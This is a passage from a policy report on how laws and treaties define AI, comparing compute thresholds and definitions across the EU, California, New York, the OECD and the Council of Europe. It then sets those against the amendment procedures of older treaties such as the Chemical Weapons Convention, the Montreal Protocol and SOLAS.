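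California's SB 1047 used the same threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10²⁶ but differs mainly in the duties it imposes. Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, with the heaviest obligations on companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Newsom seems to have accepted the threshold for reporting requirements after rejecting it as the basis for stricter rules.

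SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to consider each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The department can recommend changes to the legislature but can't make them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new thresholds from 2027. The EU gave the Commission the power to change its threshold but set no deadline for deciding whether to do so.

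New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation. Its RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. The $5 million minimum would have exempted a spelling-correction program trained on a large model's output. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and $100 million about 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the bill would have covered distilled models trained with as little as a twentieth of the compute needed for an original model to be covered.

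The bill's dollar thresholds would also have corresponded to more computing each year as prices fell. At the same price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, less than the $100 million the bill required, so a developer could have gone well past 10²⁶ without being covered, and further past it each year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the June wording matters mainly as an attempt to write a distillation rule.

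| Rule | Threshold | Compute that counts | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Pre-training, fine-tuning and making synthetic data | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| US executive order (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Training | The Secretary of Commerce |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The legislature, with yearly advice |
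| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or $5 million for distilled models | Training | The legislature |

No rule in the table counts the compute used when people run a finished model, known as inference. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach all omit it. The EU comes closest, because it counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data with a trained model, but only when that data goes into further training.

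The EU's drafters had some excuse for the gap, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, six weeks after the AI Act entered into force. California's legislators passed SB 53 a year after that release, so they did not have the same excuse. They may have decided that an incomplete number was better than one nobody could measure reliably. That is reasonable for a reporting law, but it means legislators can leave a gap open even when they know about it.

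### The OECD definition

The definition that most governments now use began as non-binding text. In May 2019 the OECD's members described an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of "human-defined objectives". They revised the wording in November 2023, one year after the release of ChatGPT.

Several of the changes reflect technical developments. The list of outputs now includes "content", which is what chatbots and image generators produce. Objectives may be "explicit or implicit" and no longer have to be defined by humans, since training can give a neural network aims that nobody wrote down. The new text also allows for some systems that keep adapting after people start to use them. Politics also affected the timing, because EU negotiators were then settling the AI Act's definition and wanted the two to match.

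The OECD's 2019 definition could still be read to cover language models. A language model works by predicting the next word, so a lawyer could plausibly have argued that it made "predictions", and the company that trained it had given it objectives. The revision removed the doubt before any court had to resolve it. A broad functional definition needed only minor changes after the largest change in AI for a generation, which is good evidence that general wording lasts. But the OECD wording is far too broad to define what a treaty prohibits, since it also covers email spam filters.

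### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, put the revised definition into a treaty. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 2, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), follows the OECD's 2023 text almost word for word.

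The OECD's members can revise their definition by agreeing on a new recommendation, but the convention's parties must follow a longer procedure under Article 28. A party, the conference of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment. The Committee may approve it after hearing the conference's opinion, and then every party has to accept it. The new text takes effect thirty days after the last acceptance. One government can therefore block the change by refusing or by not responding. If the OECD revised its definition again, the convention would keep the 2023 wording until an amendment took effect.

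The convention has some ways around this. Its conference can recommend how to interpret the text and exchange information about new technology, so the parties could record a shared reading of "infers" or "adaptiveness" without amending the text. Each party must also declare how it will deal with private companies, and may change its declaration at any time. Under its proposed declaration, the EU would deal with them through the AI Act. The convention's practical meaning for companies operating in the EU would therefore change when the Act does, even if Article 2 stays the same.

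This flexibility is possible because the convention prohibits no particular kind of AI. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and it does not oblige parties to apply it to their national security activities. Article 16 requires each government to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to that government. Schuett's "empty shell" argument fits the convention well, since the definition of AI can be broad when other articles limit the duties. The convention therefore tests a durable definition of AI, but not a definition of prohibited AI.

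### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats have spent much longer on autonomous weapons, which many governments want to ban. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limits particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) covers the work of the group of governmental experts that has led the talks since 2017. After more than ten years of discussion, states still had not agreed on a definition and were developing a "working characterisation" instead.

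The usual description of an autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. It does not mention neural networks, compute or even AI. A weapon that met the description when the talks began would still meet it with entirely different software, so technical progress has given the negotiators little reason to rewrite it.

They have argued about almost every other aspect. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which appears in the group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to delete it. They said lethality is an effect of how people use a weapon, not a property of the weapon, and that the word could create a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested keeping the word as a compromise but adding that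 it did not exclude systems that have no lethal effects or can be used without killing anyone. Israel and the United States gave this proposal initial support.

The word "identify" caused a similar dispute. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the characterisation to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, because leaving out identification could extend it to guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most other states replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that an extra condition would narrow the group's work too much. Bruun and colleagues attribute these seemingly technical disputes to states' vested interests in how many weapons a future agreement would cover.

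The group's chair proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states accepted it in 2025, including the idea that the necessary level of control depends on the circumstances, but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross held that the laws of war already require human control, while the United States called it useful guidance but not an existing obligation. India and Israel worried that the phrase did not make clear whether control was necessary during design and deployment as well as use.

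New technology could still leave some weapons outside the usual description. Suppose software proposes hundreds of targets a day to an officer who approves each one in a few seconds. The description doesn't cover this weapon because a human has intervened, although the officer may be adding very little judgement. The words on human control could cover it if states agreed on what they required, but looser wording gives a government more room to say that a few seconds was appropriate in the context.

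### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. Others said existing law was sufficient and wanted only further technical discussion of how it applied. The convention's Review Conference in Geneva, in the week of 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations.

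*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the text listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, although nobody seemed to know what that was. This was changed to a plain protocol, then to an instrument presumed to be a protocol, and then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

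Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By half past three the draft contained neither phrase, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

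Løvold's account of who objected to what is partly second-hand, because the crucial meetings were closed. He also works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) confirms the word "elaborate" and the 2028 date. It also reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement".

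Some objections raised in 2025 and 2026 concern legal force, and others concern which weapons or activities the text should cover.

| Objection | Raised by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| "Lethal" must stay in the characterisation | China, Israel, Russia, United States | Scope |
| "Lethal" must go, because it leaves a loophole | Most states | Scope |
| Without "identify", the text could cover guided missiles | India, Japan, Singapore | Scope |
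| It is unclear at which stages humans must have control | India, Israel | Scope |
| Human control is guidance, not an existing legal duty | United States | Legal force |
| Existing law is sufficient | States opposed to negotiations | Legal force |
| The text must not say "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions" | Russia, reportedly | Legal force |

None of these objections was that new technology would make the wording obsolete. The objection about guided missiles is the most similar, but guided missiles are old, and the fear was that the text would cover them from the first day. Supporters of a treaty were the ones who talked about the pace of change. Brazil's ambassador, for example, argued for starting negotiations by complaining that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

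This is weaker evidence than it looks that definitions can cope with changing technology. States that reject any binding text have no need to dispute its definitions, and a government that expected to be bound would scrutinise the wording more closely. Nobody has yet had to use the characterisation to decide a real case. The weapons talks came fairly close to a durable definition and states still could not agree to negotiate, which suggests that such a definition is not enough to get a treaty.

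### The leaders' call and the American refusal

In autumn 2026, governments that wanted rules for general-purpose AI avoided the definition. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 political leaders among its supporters, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The supporters asked companies for mandatory safety testing before release, and asked UN members to consider an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

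The call does not define those thresholds, perhaps to attract as many signatures as possible. A rough threshold could be enough, since a meeting is a mild consequence. But the institution would have to keep replacing its tests as leading models began to pass them.

The United States and China also left "AI incident" undefined when they agreed in September to set up a channel for urgent messages about such incidents. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article, compares the channel with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no shared definition of an AI incident. Officials can work out a definition as they use the channel, since a needless message does little harm.

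At the same summit, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to a White House fact sheet reported by The Tribune. Scher and colleagues use nearly the same word, "superintelligence", for something that does not yet exist and that their treaty is meant to prevent. If officials came to use the word for all AI, a ban on "superintelligence" could look like a ban on products that companies already sell. Two governments cannot change a treaty term for everyone, but drafters who choose this one would now be wise to define it.

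President Trump rejected international control on other grounds. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that at the UN on 22 September he rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He repeated the position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

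In his APEC speech, Trump gave economic reasons for opposing international regulation of AI. In the long extract printed in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he credits the technology with extraordinary prosperity and growth and says that the United States does not want to destroy its potential. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* adds his repeated warning that international rules could hold the country back in its race with China, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports his concern that regulation could hamper innovation. He did not argue that a definition would go out of date. American officials may believe that in private, but every objection he made in public would also apply to a treaty whose definition never went out of date.

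## Annexes, lists and fast amendment procedures in existing treaties

Several older treaties have procedures for quickly updating the wording of their prohibitions. Most of these treaties put their lists and numbers in a technical annex, which the parties can change more easily than the main text. How long these changes took in practice is some guide to how quickly parties to an AI treaty could lower a compute threshold.

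### Why ordinary amendment is slow

For an ordinary treaty amendment, governments negotiate and adopt a text, and each government must then ratify it, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. A state that doesn't ratify the amendment normally remains bound by the old text. Few legislatures reject amendments, but they can delay them for years.

The main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty with 193 parties, is especially hard to amend. Under *Article XV*, a third of the parties (65 states) must support holding a conference to discuss an amendment. The conference must then adopt it by a majority of all parties, with no state voting against. The amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it, so a slow parliament in one of those states can delay it for all parties.

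Shipping regulators had so much trouble with the ordinary amendment procedure that they stopped using it for most technical rules. The 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) required two-thirds of the parties to accept each change. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none had come into force when they wrote a new convention in 1974.

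### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much quicker procedure for amending its Annex on Chemicals, which has three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses. The schedules determine what states must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, and which sites its inspectors visit.

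A chemical can be a prohibited weapon without being on a schedule. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the annex's statement that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. The ban uses a general-purpose criterion, which covers every toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose.

Any party can propose a change to the schedules. Article XV then sets a time limit for most of the steps:

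1. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates the proposal within 60 days of receiving it.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving it.
3. If no party objects within another 90 days, the recommendation becomes final.
4. If any party objects, the full Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

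States do not have to ratify the change and cannot opt out of it. If nobody objects, the process takes about a year. An objection is weaker than a veto, because the Conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote when it cannot reach consensus.

### From Salisbury to Schedule 1

Governments first used this procedure after an attack in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March 2018. The attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok. The Soviet Union had developed this group of nerve agents, and none of them was on the schedules at the time. In late June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

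*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces what followed. Guatemala first raised changing the schedules on 4 April 2018, and Russia itself called for a draft decision two weeks later. But the procedure could not start without a formal proposal, and nobody made one until 16 October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. The Director-General delivered his evaluation after 59 days, and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, 90 days after the proposal. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not block it.

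Russia had also submitted five proposals. The Council rejected them as a package in February, largely because the OPCW's staff judged that one of the five did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April, just before the 90 days ran out, Russia objected to the approval of the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package. Both decisions went to the Conference, which would not meet until November.

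*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes the bargaining that preceded adoption. Russia offered to merge the two proposals into a compromise text, but the Western sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed element, and on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The additions included Novichoks and two families of carbamates, a different type of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War. They took effect on 7 June 2020.

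The update took 826 days from the attack, or about two years and three months. Governments took the first 226 days to make a formal proposal, and another 317 days passed between the Council's recommendation and the Conference's decision. If nobody had objected, the Novichoks could have been on the list by about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier. Russia gained something from its objection, since most of its own proposal was adopted along with the one it had delayed.

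The 826 days also do not include a much longer delay. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about the Novichok programme by the 1990s but kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new class of poison. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but had no information they could verify. A similar delay could occur with AI, because a government that learned of a much cheaper way to train dangerous models might not want to explain to every other party why the compute threshold needed lowering.

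### Broad entries and near misses

The sponsors disagreed about how widely to define the new entries. The Western proposal described two families by their chemical structure and let four parts of the molecule vary. Kelle cites an estimate that this covers about 3 × 10¹¹ possible molecules, even leaving out some of the permitted variations. Russia's entries for the same families covered seven molecules. Russia and other critics complained that the Western proposal might include substances of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might still not be enough.

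Even the broad version soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, less than three months after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. Its structure combined features of several chemicals the parties had just added. Costanzi and Koblentz had already warned about gaps, including a whole family of Novichoks that remained unlisted and an entry that covered a single compound but not closely related ones.

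Using an unlisted nerve agent as a weapon was already illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but states had no duty to declare such agents or open the relevant facilities to routine OPCW inspection. An AI treaty that defined its ban by a compute threshold alone would have no general criterion to cover systems below the threshold.

The 180-day wait also creates a problem. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that a state did not have to declare a facility it had dismantled before the change took effect. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. AI developers could take even more advantage of a waiting period. A company that learned in December that a lower threshold would apply from June could finish a large training run under the old one.

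### Adjusting a number and adding a substance

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has separate procedures for changing limits and for adding substances. Its parties can make "adjustments" to the limits on substances it already controls. They base each adjustment on scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments, and must receive the proposed text at least six months before the meeting where they consider it.

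If the parties cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. A party can opt out only by leaving the protocol. In practice the parties have relied on consensus, but a government that could be outvoted still has less reason to hold out.

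Adjustments have greatly changed the protocol. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Through adjustments in 1990 and 1992, the parties agreed instead to cut use to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for essential uses.

The final stage, from adoption to entry into force, took about eight months in the three cases with available dates. The first adjustments, adopted in London on 29 June 1990, entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Most of the adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 entered into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). In September 2007 the parties agreed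 to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less harmful replacement for CFCs, sooner than planned, and the change became binding on all parties on 14 May 2008. IISD (2008) reports that they were reacting to a rise in HCFC production in developing countries, which a subsidy scheme under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had unintentionally encouraged.

Adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments first proposed controlling HFCs under the protocol in 2009 and adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, but only for states that had ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) records 169 ratifications by 7 November 2025. The protocol has 198 parties, so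 29 had not ratified the amendment nine years after its adoption.

Parties to an AI treaty would face the same division. Cutting a training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP resembles an adjustment, because it tightens a control every party has already accepted. Extending the treaty to inference compute, or to a kind of training the text does not count, is closer to the Kigali Amendment. Drafters could put both kinds of change under the quick procedure if governments agreed, but states accepted automatic adjustments for chemicals they had already agreed to control, and few would agree in advance to controls on something nobody had yet identified.

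### Tacit acceptance at sea

Under the 1960 SOLAS convention, technical changes did not take effect if governments did nothing. Under the 1974 convention that replaced it, most technical changes take effect on a set date unless enough parties object, a procedure called tacit acceptance. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reproduces the rules in one of its schedules.

Any party to the convention can propose a change. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, circulates the proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. The committee, enlarged to include all parties, can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Governments then have two years to object, or as little as one year if two-thirds of those voting choose a shorter period. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object,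 or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends.

The shortest possible route takes two years from the proposal, and the standard one takes three. Two-thirds of the parties must still expressly accept changes to the convention's articles and the first chapter of its annex, so the quick route does not apply to the treaty's basic obligations.

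A government that objects within the period is exempt from the change until it withdraws its objection. A government that does not object can still delay applying the change for up to a year. However, other parties do not have to recognise an objecting government's ship certificates on the matters the change covers, so shipowners whose vessels might run into trouble in foreign ports have a strong reason to want their government to accept. Changes to the structure of ships normally apply only to new ships, which makes the changes easier to accept and leaves old ships in service for decades.

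After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance to introduce security rules for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect on 1 July 2004. That was nearly three years after the attacks, even though the United States pressed for speed and few governments opposed the aim.

### Drug lists and new drugs

Governments have more experience updating lists of drugs than lists of weapons. The two main UN drug treaties, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, sort drugs into schedules with different levels of control. Any party, or the World Health Organization (WHO), can start the process of changing a schedule by notifying the UN Secretary-General. The WHO assesses the drug's medical value and its potential for abuse and dependence, and the 53 governments on the UN Commission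 on Narcotic Drugs then vote.

Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can add a substance to the control lists by a simple majority of those voting. The decision takes effect for each party when that party receives notice, and no party can opt out. The commission can also order provisional controls while the WHO completes its assessment. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances requires two-thirds of the commission's members and gives parties 180 days to prepare. In exceptional circumstances, a party can refuse some of the controls on a newly listed substance, but it must still apply a minimum set, including rules on trade. Under either treaty, a party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a decision, but the decision stays in force during the review.

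These procedures are fast by the standards of international law, but chemists have still produced new drugs faster than the commission has listed them. A small change to a listed molecule can produce an unlisted drug with similar effects. Sellers call these drugs "legal highs", and officials call them new psychoactive substances. The UN's drugs office has recorded more than a thousand, far more than the commission has ever scheduled.

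Most of the delay in bringing mephedrone, a stimulant that became popular in Britain around 2009, under international control came before the vote. Britain banned it in April 2010. The commission did not add it to the schedules of the 1971 convention until March 2015, and the controls took full effect that November. The vote and the waiting period accounted for less than eight months of the five and a half years between the British ban and full international control. Much of the rest was spent gathering evidence of harm, which is scarce until many people have taken a drug. This is a small version of Collingridge's dilemma, since by the time the WHO could make a solid case, the makers had moved on to other molecules.

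AI developers could try to avoid a listed training method by finding an unlisted substitute, much as the makers of mephedrone did with drugs. This would probably take them longer than it takes a chemist to change a molecule, because the new method must still produce a capable model. But a treaty body would also find it harder to assess the new method than to analyse a pill.

### Update times compared

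The table compares these changes with a compute threshold. The last column shows how much the compute needed for a given capability would fall over the period in the third column if it fell by a factor of three each year. That rate is close to the central estimate that Ho and colleagues published in 2024.

| Change | Adoption to entry into force | Whole period, and its starting point | Who is bound | Fall in compute needed |
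|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC adjustment, 2007 | 8 months | At least 14 months, from circulation of the proposal | All parties | 3.5-fold |
| Novichoks on Schedule 1 | 6 months | 27 months, from the Salisbury attack | All parties | 12-fold |
| SOLAS security rules | 19 months | 34 months, from the September 2001 attacks | All parties except objectors | 22-fold |
| Mephedrone scheduling | 8 months | 5.6 years, from Britain's ban | All parties, with a partial opt-out | About 450-fold |
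| Kigali Amendment | 26 months | Almost 10 years, from the first proposals | States that ratify | About 40,000-fold |

The whole periods are only roughly comparable because they start at different points. The adjustment looks quickest partly because its period is measured from a proposal, when somebody had already noticed the problem and drafted a solution.

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold safety margin lasts 2.1 years. Parties moving at the pace of the HCFC adjustment would lower the threshold in time, but at the pace of the Novichok decision they would be about two months late. At sixfold a year, the margin lasts about 15 months, and a change at the HCFC pace would take effect with a few weeks to spare if the parties proposed it on the first day. At MIRI's sixtyfold catch-up rate, the margin would run out in less than the eight months between adoption and entry into force.

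Drafters could shorten the formal waiting periods. Chemical companies need time to prepare declarations, and shipowners need time to refit vessels, but a developer can cancel a planned training run in a day. If the parties to an AI treaty set the final wait at 30 days instead of 180, the Novichok timetable would fall from 27 months to 22, slightly less than the 2.1 years. Drafters have much less control over how long it takes to notice a problem and agree on a response, which took most of the time for both Novichoks and mephedrone.

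Parties to a treaty with a quick amendment procedure do not necessarily use it often. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules stayed the same for 23 years after it entered into force in 1997. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, but five of those were in the first ten years. SOLAS has one of the slower procedures in the table, yet governments amend its technical rules nearly every year. A permanent committee of specialists meets regularly to consider changes, and the shipping industry needs common rules to trade.

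### Where the quick procedures stop working

Fast amendment procedures work best when the parties already agree on what a list is for. The OPCW's scientific advisers found no commercial use for the Novichok families they reviewed, so listing them had almost no effect on industry. Even Russia, which objected to one proposal, wanted the schedules extended. By contrast, every reduction in a compute threshold would ban models that companies had hoped to sell and armed forces had hoped to use.

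The Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, shows that a few governments can block a listing when it has commercial costs. Exporters can still sell a listed chemical, but they need the informed consent of the importing country. The procedure for adding a chemical to the treaty's annex is simple, but it requires the parties to reach consensus, on the advice of an expert committee. The committee has concluded that chrysotile asbestos meets the criteria, but a few governments disagree that it should be listed and have blocked it at one meeting after another since 2006.

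Voting can overcome this kind of disagreement. In December 2020 the UN drugs commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention. The change applied to every party despite the narrow vote. But the vote came almost two years after the WHO recommended the change, and it had little practical effect because cannabis remained on another schedule. Governments will probably insist on much stronger protection from being outvoted before they let a majority limit technology they consider vital to their defence.

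A right to object protects states, but it can restore the veto that a fast procedure was meant to remove, depending on how many objections are needed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one objection to a change in the chemical schedules sends the question to the Conference, where two-thirds can still approve it. Blocking an amendment under SOLAS takes objections from more than a third of the parties or from governments with half of the world's shipping. If an AI treaty copied the second SOLAS test but measured shares of advanced AI chips instead of ships, the United States might be able to block every change on its own.

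If a treaty lets objectors opt out of an amendment, no party can veto it for the others, but the parties end up bound by different rules. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling, but its treaty exempts any government that objects in time. Norway objected, and it still hunts whales commercially without breaching the treaty. The moratorium has still protected most whales, because Norway's catch does not cancel out other countries' restraint.

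Opt-outs would do more damage to a ban on dangerous AI. If one state kept the old compute threshold, developers elsewhere could move their training runs there, and a model trained there could be copied or used worldwide. A penalty like the one SOLAS attaches to objections would help somewhat if other parties refused to sell chips to the objecting state or buy its AI services. But it would be harder to enforce than the SOLAS penalty, because a copied model can cross a border without officials noticing, whereas port inspectors can see a ship arrive.

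### Review conferences and expiry dates

A fast amendment procedure is useful only if somebody starts it, so many treaties require the parties to meet at fixed intervals and consider whether the text still works. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall 243-fold in that time, so an AI treaty would need much more frequent reviews.

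Review conferences also tend to take up every dispute between the parties at once. The OPCW's members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference in November 2018, with the Novichok proposals already before them. A year later the same governments added the Novichoks by consensus, perhaps because they could settle this narrower question without resolving their dispute over Syria's use of chemical weapons. Kelle recommended using the next review, in May 2023, to reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion, but that conference also ended without an agreed document.

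An expiry date puts more pressure on the parties, because the treaty ends if they do nothing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons used that decision to obtain stronger reviews and new commitments on disarmament. They then agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, which has left them with less leverage since.

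The danger is that the parties reach the expiry date without agreeing. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a single five-year extension. The two governments used it in 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. If a ban on dangerous AI ended this way, the main beneficiaries would be the states that wanted it least.

Drafters could instead attach the expiry date to the compute threshold alone. In any year when the parties did not agree on a new number, the threshold would fall by a factor written into the treaty. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol lowers the permitted amount of a chemical on dates set years ahead unless the parties adjust the timetable. A government that blocked every decision on the AI threshold would get a stricter ban. This would discourage obstruction once the treaty was in force, but the governments most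 likely to obstruct would also be less willing to join.

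## Older agreements that fixed a number, named a technology or banned a purpose

Parties to a treaty need a fast amendment procedure only if its definitions become outdated. Some older agreements have kept the same definitions for decades, while others needed changes almost every year. These agreements defined what they limited by a number, a technology or a purpose, and AI negotiators can compare how long each kind of definition lasted.

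### Tonnage limits and the ships built to fit them

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist. A new battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. The treaty also capped each navy's total battleship tonnage, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Cruisers could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, with no limit on their number.

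Naval architects began designing ships right up to the limits. Most cruisers had been much smaller than 10,000 tons, but the signatories now built "treaty cruisers" of about that size. Britain put all the main guns of its battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* in front of the bridge to save weight by shortening the area that needed heavy armour. The treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it outside the country's carrier allowance. Governments closed this loophole in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, while Japan was still building the ship.

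The tonnage limits nevertheless kept most of their meaning for 14 years, because naval engineering improved slowly. Designers saved weight by improving engines and welding hulls instead of riveting them, but a 35,000-ton battleship of 1936 was still recognisably the kind of ship the negotiators had in mind. AI training efficiency may be tripling every year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost five-million-fold over 14 years.

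The treaty ended for political reasons. Japan wanted a fleet as large as the American and British ones, gave notice in December 1934, and was free of the limits two years later. By then the limits on battleships mattered less than they had in 1922, because aircraft carriers were becoming more important. The treaty had contributed to this shift by letting the United States finish two battlecruisers as carriers instead of scrapping them.

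### The 150-kiloton test limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests of nuclear weapons to a yield of 150 kilotons. A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, roughly that of a thousand tons of TNT, so the limit stays the same when weapon designs change. The parties have never needed to change the number.

They did argue about how to measure it. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground test from the size of the shock wave, using a formula of the form

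magnitude = *a* + *b* log₁₀(yield).

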